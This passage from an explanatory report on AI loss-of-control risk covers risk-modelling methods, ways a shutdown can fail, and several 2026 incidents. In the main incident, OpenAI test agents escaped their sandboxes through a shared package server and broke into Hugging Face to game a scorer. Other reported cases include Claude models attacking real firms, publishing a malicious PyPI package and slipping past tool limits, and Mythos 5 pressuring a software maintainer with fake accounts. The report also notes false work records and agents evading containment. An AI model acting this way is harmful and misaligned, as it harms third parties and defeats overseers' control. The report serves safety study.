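of projects, against 0.2 if they were unrelated. The total for the tree rises from 0.0002 to 0.00032.

However, a network includes only the links its modelers thought to include. Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models, for example, leave out the likely link between how often attacks succeed and how many people attempt them.

Murray and colleagues designed the method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but tested it extensively only on cyber offence. The companion work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), is also about people who use AI to attack others. Loss of control is much harder to fit into the six stages. Murray and colleagues note that the third stage has no clear meaning there, because a world without an AI system has no risk of losing control of one. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues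 (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, go further and argue that every stage of such modelling fails for this risk. Nobody has established how to divide loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has ever happened, and tests of model tendencies are too immature to supply the numbers.

The indicators are also poorly suited to modelling staff decisions. A benchmark score may help an expert judge how well a model writes malware, but it is very little help in predicting whether a manager will switch off a useful agent.

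### Shutting a system down as a control action

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from a school of safety engineering associated with Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control and does not need probabilities. An analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, gives commands, receives feedback and has a model of the situation that may be wrong or out of date. For each command, the analyst considers how it could be missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon, and then looks for what might cause that.

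Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to compile a list of causes of loss of control that other analysts could consult. They studied the simplest arrangement, in which people oversee a process that includes an AI system, and looked only at the period when the system is in use. They tried the list on an imaginary case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots, and human overseers can take the agent out of use if it performs badly.

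Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent, and based the company's safeguards on what real developers have published. They analyzed seven control actions, two of which were orders to shut down a running copy of the agent, one from an engineer and one from the safety team. With help from a language model, they produced about 250 scenarios in which an action went wrong and grouped them into 35 general types.

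Together the two studies cover all four ways in which a shutdown can go wrong:

| Problem | Example | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The safety team leaves a model running while it produces dangerous output | The team assumes that somebody else is dealing with it |
| Wrong | The team shuts down a model that is working normally | An earlier accident has made the team too quick to act |
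| Late | The team acts after the model has already produced harmful output | The alert waits in a queue, or the decision has to pass through a slow procedure |
| Stopped too soon | The intelligence agency takes its agent out of use but then brings it back | The overseers wrongly believe that it is now safe |

The last row comes from Barrett and colleagues. Carlucci and colleagues left that part of their own table blank for all seven actions. This makes sense for shutdown, because killing one running copy of a program takes only a moment. Keeping a system out of service is a different action that can last for months, and an analyst who lists only the shutdown could miss the danger that people restart the system too early.

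People can fail to shut down an AI system, or do it too late, for many reasons unrelated to how clever the system is. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but are unwilling to because the business earns money from it, a vital service depends on it or they have staked their reputation on it. Controllers may also relax a safety rule after a period without accidents, even though the lack of accidents may have been luck. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues studied, staff can get used to false alarms and fail to respond to a real one. After a mistaken shutdown, people may also trust the next shutdown order less.

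A shutdown can also fail after somebody has given the order. The shutdown procedure may need the program's cooperation, or processes the program started may keep running without it. Automated systems may already have passed its output along. Barrett and colleagues add cases in which the AI system obeys only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals. They also include a case that counts against automatic obedience, in which a well-meaning system refuses a command because it correctly judges that obeying would be dangerous.

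Somebody must also have the authority to give the order. Carlucci and colleagues compared the developers' published safety frameworks and found an official who could allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but none with a matching power to narrow a model's use. The documents mentioned a power to pause or restrict models but did not specify who held it. The companies may well have assigned these powers internally, but an outsider cannot check, and staff who are unsure who may stop a model will probably lose time when they need to stop it.

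### Losing control without a single failure

The two STPA studies give related reasons for not relying on fault and event trees. Carlucci and colleagues argue that these trees trace accidents to failed parts and require a clearly identifiable event that starts the accident. If an organisation loses control gradually, there may be no such event, and every part may be working as intended. Barrett and colleagues draw on Leveson's observation that controls often decay as people become complacent. Weaknesses accumulate until a trigger exposes them, which resembles the state of vulnerability that Stix and colleagues describe. Investigators who concentrate on the trigger leave the other weaknesses in place.

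To look for gradual change, Carlucci and colleagues also used functional resonance analysis, which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a bad result. They divided the work around the coding agent into six functions. One, setting policies and permissions, shapes four others: the developers' instructions, the agent's coding, the review of its code and the monitoring. Over some months, staff might approve more and more exceptions to the permissions, remove monitoring rules that had never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the amount of AI-written code grew. Each decision would be reasonable by itself, but all of them would come from the same wish for faster work and fewer false alarms, so the controls would weaken together.

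Suppose that in the invented tree the probabilities of granting access, missing misconduct, continuing after an alert and failing to contain the agent all rise by a fifth, to 0.6, 0.12, 0.48 and 0.06. The total slightly more than doubles, from 0.0002 to about 0.00041, though nobody would describe any of the four changes as a failure. So a tree can represent gradual decline if somebody keeps updating the numbers. The criticism is still strong, because that person would first have to notice the decline, and the tree doesn't help with that.

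Controls can also become less effective even if no one relaxes them. If the company replaces the model overnight with a more capable one, the monitoring will still be set up for the old one. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code may check that the two match instead of judging the code independently. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that runs after an agent finishes a session, so a warning may arrive after the company has accepted the code.

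These findings are still hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, which describe how companies say they work, and had no operational data to confirm that controls decay in this way. They expect that other analysts would draw the system differently and find different hazards. Functional resonance analysis also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately avoids its monitors. Barrett and colleagues leave out groups of interacting AI agents and systems that modify themselves, both of which could be especially hard to control.

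Neither study shows which problem a company should fix first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs, because estimates of likelihood based on public documents would look more reliable than they were. They recommend that developers track figures such as the time between an alert and a response, the number and age of exceptions to permissions, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. An auditor would see the full figures, and the public would see a summary. These figures could also give the quantitative method data it lacks, because they measure what staff do rather than what the model can do.

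### Open problems

Jackson and colleagues drew up their list of unsolved problems after a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They concentrated on misuse and some forms of loss of control. One problem is that most current models treat steps as independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Including the dependencies between steps takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of steps. Five steps have 10 pairs, and ten steps have 45. Estimating all those dependencies may add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a good argument for small models.

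Analysts of cyberattacks share a catalogue of the steps attackers take, called MITRE ATT&CK. No such catalogue exists for loss of control, so two groups could model the same danger with different steps and have trouble comparing their results. Most models also show only one likely path against one fixed set of defences, although attackers and defenders adapt within days and AI systems change from month to month.

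No set of scenarios covers everything that could go wrong, so the total from a risk model may be only a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a danger is large enough to deserve attention, or help a company compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Adding detail to each scenario may not help, because a complicated model built on poor data may look accurate even though its result depends on guesses.

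Experts' guesses are also hard to replace. Benchmarks show whether a model has an ability, but not how often its use would lead to harm, and few experts know both AI and the relevant field. Language models could replace the experts at lower cost, but AI systems would then be estimating the dangers of AI, and a capable model might have goals that favor a low estimate.

Analysts also can't check the final figure against past events, as an insurer can with a flood model, because these models are meant to prevent the events that would test them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model through experiments and recording the assumptions behind each number, so that analysts notice when an assumption no longer holds. Analysts should then revise the analysis when a new AI model is released or a new kind of attack appears, without waiting for a fixed date.

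They also recommend using several models with different structures. If two models disagree about the expected damage but both rank limits on network access above extra monitoring, a company can reasonably choose the limits. This works only if the models don't share a mistaken assumption, such as that staff will always respond to an alert.

Developers are the best informed about their own systems when it comes to building and maintaining risk models, but they have strong commercial reasons to make the risks look small. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce a basic risk model that outside evaluators could then challenge with independent information. Participants also warned against letting one organisation advise a developer and later audit it. They suggested legal protection for those who report a risk before anyone has fixed it, since a company that could be sued over its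 own warning has a good reason not to write it down.

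## What did people decide before and during the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI did not learn that they were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, this was the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

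Almost everything known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI. Its technical report, published on 26 August, gives precise times for the agents' actions but rarely explains why staff acted as they did, and the company was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signs. Any estimate of what a different choice would have prevented therefore has to rest mainly on how the agents behaved when they met an obstacle.

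### How OpenAI set up the tests

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do so it could choose suitable safeguards before release. It therefore ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous requests to its public models. It also left out the standing instructions for its commercial agents to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they go ahead.

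OpenAI could hardly have kept the classifiers, because they block the activity that ExploitGym measures. It could probably have kept the standing instructions. After the incident, OpenAI reran the tests with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. These preliminary experiments showed that the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

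It is hard to say how much of the attack a 100-fold reduction would have prevented. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 700 agents in the attack. If each agent had been a hundredth as likely to join, about seven would have joined. Seven might have been enough, because a single agent found both the leaked Hugging Face passwords and the first way to read files on the company's servers. But they would have had far less help from other agents, so the attack would probably have been much smaller and might not have happened at all. OpenAI's figure also describes how large the reduction can be, and the typical reduction may be smaller.

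The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. Many tasks require extra software packages, so OpenAI let the agents use a package server, which downloads packages from the internet and passes them on. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, and many test runs logged in to it with the same credential. Agents could write to the server as well as read from it. Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that they could therefore leave messages for one another without breaking into anything.

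OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, but agents were soon exchanging messages again using only the permissions they needed to install packages. To keep the agents apart, OpenAI would have had to give each run its own server, or load the packages in advance and provide no server.

There is good evidence that this would have worked. On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox into the machine around it and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent got online only by exploiting the package server. Without the server, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have failed at this point, although agents that had already found several previously unknown flaws might have found another. Some other runs had an approved route to web pages, which agents had misused in May, so OpenAI would have had to secure that too.

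### Tasks that no model had solved

Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI let some of the agents reason for far longer than its products allow, again to find the limits of what they could do.

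OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of the unsolved tasks have no legitimate solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

OpenAI could have removed the 198 tasks, or allowed an agent to stop and report that a task looked impossible. Either would probably have kept most agents off the message board, since few agents with solvable tasks seem to have needed it. Removing the tasks would have weakened the test, which is meant to detect when a model solves a task for the first time. It would also have left in place any tasks that were impossible by accident. The trouble began with two such accidents, and OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it cannot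 easily make sure every problem has a solution.

### What a team saw in May

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents. Its attack on the package server failed but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent lacked a file it needed, so it put a note on the server to ask whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, they were also reaching the internet through the server.

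Around that time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who dealt with the server in July didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about its discovery or whom it told.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the order of events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, while the message board was still there. If the team had got the server closed or the training postponed in the two weeks before that, the new model would have learned in an environment without a ready-made message board or a hidden route to the internet.

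This would probably have changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that agents wrote during a training run that contributed to the model, and found that they had probed the infrastructure around them more and more often. The more serious kinds of forbidden communication also rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this, because agents that got around a restriction often completed the task. In a comment the day after publishing the timeline, Willison (2026) suspected that the start of the trouble in training was key to understanding what went wrong.

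An earlier response might have weakened these habits without preventing them. OpenAI also found rare cases of improvised messaging in the training of other models, and believes the behavior spread from exercises in which agents were supposed to work together. A model trained on a clean server would have had less practice, but it might still have invented a message board in July.

A second warning came on 26 May. In an unrelated run, agents used passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack. Still, anyone who had known about it would have had reason to suspect OpenAI's agents as soon as Hugging Face reported an intrusion.

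### The advice of 27 June

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator powers over the package server. The next day, a security tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

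The problem was detected and correctly diagnosed, but people then made the wrong decision about whether to carry on after the warning. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One plausible explanation is that staff took the alert as a sign that the test was working, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. If so, they were judging whether the behaviour was normal for an attacker and overlooked the more important fact that the agents were attacking OpenAI's own server instead of the programs in their tasks.

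If the staff had stopped the run, its agents would almost certainly have done no more damage. In the following week the agents gave themselves a lasting way to run commands on the server, and on 4 July they overloaded it and caused an outage. They could do this only while OpenAI kept them running. What happened on 12 July also suggests that stopping agents works. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why they stopped, but the attack faded afterwards.

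It is much less certain that stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to use the interruption to find out why the agents were behaving this way. It did halt such tests eight days later, but the attack still happened.

### The repair and the restart

On 5 July, staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken over the package server. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator powers, limited the kinds of request agents could make, and removed the shared credential from new runs. They also told JFrog about the flaw. The replacement server started empty, which erased the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

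The repair closed the old route to the internet. On 6 July, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the new server and failed each time. But agents that started on 7 July found another way out through the same server in about three hours. The first agents in the records that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC that day, and OpenAI dates the first successful connection to 00:06 on 8 July.

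The staff had treated the problem as a break-in and fixed the flaw behind it, but they had not changed the conditions that made the break-in likely. Thousands of persistent agents, many with tasks they could not solve, still shared a server connected to the internet. The team that noticed the messages in May and the responders of 27 June each had useful information. Someone who combined it would have seen agents getting around restrictions for eight weeks, in different runs and by different methods, and would have had little reason to expect one repair to stop them.

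Keeping the tests paused would have helped Hugging Face more reliably than changing any other decision. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym after resuming the tests, and without the restart there would have been no agents to carry out this attack. But a longer pause would only have postponed the danger unless OpenAI had also learned about the message board or separated the agents from the server. OpenAI could instead have restarted immediately with the packages loaded in advance, which would have delayed the research less and probably protected Hugging Face nearly as well.

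### Five days of attack

The agents moved quickly once they were online.

| Date in July (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 8 | Reached the internet and set up new message boards |
| 9 | Took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base |
| 10 | Found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that were exposed in public |
| 11 | Read secret data from Hugging Face's servers in the early morning and ran their own commands there in the afternoon |
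| 12 | Gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 | Copied private source code before Hugging Face shut them out |

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. The attackers ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the attackers had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

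OpenAI's account records no staff decisions about the attack during these days, because the staff didn't know it was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from the account that the company's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI has since extended a system that reads what agents write while they reason, and believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

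This is believable, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But while reviewing the incident, OpenAI tuned its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the incident is an easy test for any system that has benefited from that work. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who received a correct alert on 27 June let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

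### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about the scoring program, so that they could trick it. Wijk and colleagues found that they already had the answers to the test, which early reports, including one by The Decoder, had said they were trying to steal. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scoring program would check how they had got the flag.

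Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the motives of 100 of the attackers that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, and 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. So the early reports were more incomplete than wrong. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes the agents' worries about the scorer.

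OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag. Agents were told to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other method would fail, but they could have submitted their calculated flags and passed. Most of the attack therefore served to get around a rule that nobody was enforcing. The choice not to enforce it probably made little difference, because the agents would have had the same reason to cheat if OpenAI had enforced it. Telling them that any correct flag would pass might have ended their search for the scorer, but it would have made the test useless.

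### How much the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three of them spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

The inquiry provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about the people involved. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators saw were from 7 July onwards, so they could not check what the team did in May, why the on-call staff gave the advice of 27 June, or who knew what when testing resumed. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside their remit.

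OpenAI did not pay Wijk and colleagues, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The company could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They also admit that they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

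The roughly 1,300 transcripts, often millions of words or word fragments long, were far too much for the three investigators to read. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found it making mistakes and judging the agents too favorably, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from stored files that the investigators could cross-check, but the percentages for motives are less reliable.

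### From the disclosure to the last copy

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI tools that sort through security signals. By 16 July, when it went public, it had rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. These had the kind of safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for its tests, and they blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself.

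On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents in short-lived sandboxes, apparently built on software for security research. OpenAI had been running agents of that kind for over a week. If it had searched its own records for connections to Hugging Face, it would probably have found the link quickly, because it needed only about a day once it started looking. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out on 13 July, but the search could still have protected OpenAI.

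OpenAI's agents were still active inside the company. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a security tool raised an alert about the package server, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security software. They also took control of the machine that hosted the server and created an administrator account. Staff could have prevented most of this by stopping the runs first and investigating afterwards. If the alert had been false, they would have lost some test results.

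The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply what its agents had done. It blocked ExploitGym completely and announced its role on 21 July.

Withdrawing the model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that every run using the model or its close relatives had been shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the models' parameters. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI describes this version as little used and does not connect it with any further break-in, but for six days people had reason to think the shutdown was complete. A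 complete list of copies would almost certainly have let staff find the remaining version sooner.

### A familiar security failure or a warning about misalignment?

Horatau, a security engineer, considers the incident a kind of failure that security teams have known about for decades. OpenAI put agents skilled at hacking into separate sandboxes but gave them all access to one internet-connected server. Designers of web browsers and similar software assume that someone will eventually break out of a sandbox, so they add more barriers behind it. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* adds that containers, the lightweight partitions often used to separate programs on one machine, don't reliably isolate them.

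The strongest support for this view is that ordinary precautions worked where they existed. The network controls stopped the agent that tried to go online directly on 9 July. A human intruder with the same access could also have used the package server to get out. Horatau is less convincing about the agents' return to power on 19 July, which he blames on an incomplete clean-up after the first break-in. OpenAI had started a fresh server on 6 July and dates the theft of the server's signing key to 13 July. The leftover material therefore probably came from a second break-in, after the repair, that OpenAI had not yet noticed.

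OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and lists four kinds of misalignment behind it: cheating to earn a reward, refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. The best evidence of this misalignment is what the agents wrote. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that it was going beyond the intended scope, but decided to carry on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. An insecure server explains how such an agent could reach Hugging Face, but doesn't explain why it chose to attack.

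Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% joined in. They found one agent that refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, although these were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people.

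These figures do not show how OpenAI's agents behave in general, because most of the agents it launched never appeared on the board, and those that did were mainly stuck on unsolved tasks. The 100-fold reduction with the production setup also shows that the agents' behaviour depends heavily on the conditions. That result is encouraging for customers, who get the production setup, but less so for researchers, because a model that respects limits only when given the right instructions is most dangerous in tests that leave them out. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thezvi criticises AI companies for leaving models unsupervised for long periods with lowered safeguards and instructions to hack.

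The two readings are compatible. Better isolation would most likely have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do, so the security reading better shows what OpenAI should have done differently in July. The misalignment reading is more useful for judging what to expect next, because when somebody closed one way out, the agents looked for another within hours. Ordinary software does not do that, and more capable agents will probably be harder to contain.

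Like the database deletion, the incident was a loss of control under the European definition but not under the stricter international one. The agents depended on runs that OpenAI had started on its own computers, and the company regained control by stopping those runs.

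## How much do limits on tools, networks and permissions achieve?

An operator can limit what an AI agent does by removing an affordance, for example by running the agent on a machine with no network connection. The operator can also keep the affordance but narrow the permission, for example by letting the agent download files from only one server. Narrowing the permission keeps the agent more useful, but it works only if software enforces the rule correctly every time. OpenAI had used this approach for the package server through which its agents escaped in July 2026.

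Stix and colleagues recommend first asking whether the task needs the affordance. If it does, the operator should consider every action it would allow, then use permissions to rule out as many of the harmful ones as feasible. This is difficult because permissions that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together.

### One coding agent, five permissions

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to repair a fault in its checkout program. If the agent can only read the program's files, it can find the fault and suggest a repair, but a programmer has to make the change and test it. The agent may also find passwords or customer records left among the files. If it has no other way to send data out, these can leak only through its answer, which goes to the shop's staff. The shop can reduce the risk further by giving the agent access to only one folder.

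An agent that can also write files and run the program can make the repair and check that it works, which saves the programmer most of the effort. It can also delete or corrupt files, as with the deleted database, but if it works on a copy the shop loses almost nothing. Less obviously, it could add a security flaw, by accident or on purpose. The flaw reaches the live site as soon as staff install the new code, so working on a copy doesn't help unless someone checks the code first.

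Permission to install packages lets the agent build the whole program, since most modern software relies on packages written by other people. But those packages are strangers' code, and they usually run with the same permissions as the agent. The agent also needs some network access to the server that hosts them. The shop can largely avoid both problems by loading a set of approved packages in advance, though work will stall whenever the agent needs one that isn't in the set.

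With internet access, the agent can read current documentation, look up error messages and see how the payment company's service responds. Up to this point, nearly all the damage would fall on the shop and its customers, but an agent that is online can also attack people who have nothing to do with the shop and send out anything it has read.

Finally, the shop could give the agent credentials, such as the passwords to the live site and to the shop's account with the payment company. The agent could then do the whole job, from publishing the repair to refunding customers who had paid twice. It could also take the site down or send money to the wrong people, and other systems would treat its actions as the shop's own. It would be safer to give the agent a credential that works for only one system and expires within an hour, or to have a separate program hold the credential and make only certain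 kinds of request for the agent.

For this repair, the shop would probably get most of the benefit from the first three permissions, with the packages loaded in advance, because a programmer can look up a document or publish finished code in a few minutes. That would not be true of an agent that had to keep the site running all night.

The effect of one permission also depends on the others. An agent that can read customer records but has no network connection cannot leak them. Internet access weakens any limit on credentials, because the agent can find working credentials that people have left in public. OpenAI (2026) reported that during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left where anyone could find it.

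### Services that extend an agent's reach

An agent that can contact a service can also reach whatever that service will contact on request. To find out everything an agent can reach, an operator has to list the services the agent can contact, add everything those services can contact on its behalf, and repeat until the list stops growing. At OpenAI, this would have put the package server on the list in the first step and the internet in the second.

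Outside services can also defeat a limit on the agent's own tools. Anthropic limits the length of web addresses in some of the tools that its Claude models use to fetch web pages, to block unwanted actions such as attacks hidden in a request. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how several models used free link shorteners to get around the limits, which the tools still enforced but which no longer served their purpose.

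In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI advised developers to test every service a model could reach during training by attacking it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this includes the store of saved web pages that a developer might provide in place of the internet.

### Four incidents behind one open connection

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden flag from a simulated network, and the prompt said that it had no internet access. But the test environments, built by the security company Irregular, were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no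 limits on where the models could look for the flag.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with the same name as a real company. It attacked the real company in four runs, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, an internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

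Anthropic was most concerned about the fourth case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. This gave the model a way into any machine that installed the package. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model had not chosen this company as a target, but it used credentials from the scanner to get into the company's database.

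Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. This is convincing because the models used an open connection and did not have to break out of anything. Testing the connection before the exercises began would probably have prevented all four incidents.

An open connection or other excess permission is easy to miss because everything keeps running normally, whereas a missing permission makes a task fail and somebody complains. Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, which took place in January, until August. The company had started looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

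Blocking everything and listing the exceptions is safer than allowing everything and listing the prohibitions, because a forgotten exception gives the agent an error message, while a forgotten prohibition gives it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the prompt had given the models false information. By September it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. In reruns, stronger hints that the environment was real made no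 meaningful difference, and Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised it.

The false prompt still mattered because it gave the models a reason to explain away what they saw. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as a fact about the environment. An instruction still applies when a configuration error would make the statement of fact false.

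### The UK test with the internet switched on

AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what they could do in the hands of an attacker, according to its *Incident Report*. For its July 2026 test, it gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. The prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

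AISI ran 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July and found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical report, quoted by Willison. Two of the cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the fourth day, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

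AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether the attack would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper also reports similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

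The replay was a simulation, so a model that decided its target was simulated was correct, though for bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems right, because Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way in the original test, when the people were real.

The researchers changed what the model knew about its target but did not forbid the attack. A clear prohibition may work better, as OpenAI's reruns of its July tests suggest. But operators have very weak protection if they rely on a model to hold back once it learns that a person is real. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

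### Real websites and a false police tip

The October cases were milder, but they arose in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that submitted real forms, ran commands on someone else's server, reached data that required a fee or token, and got around limits on their tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

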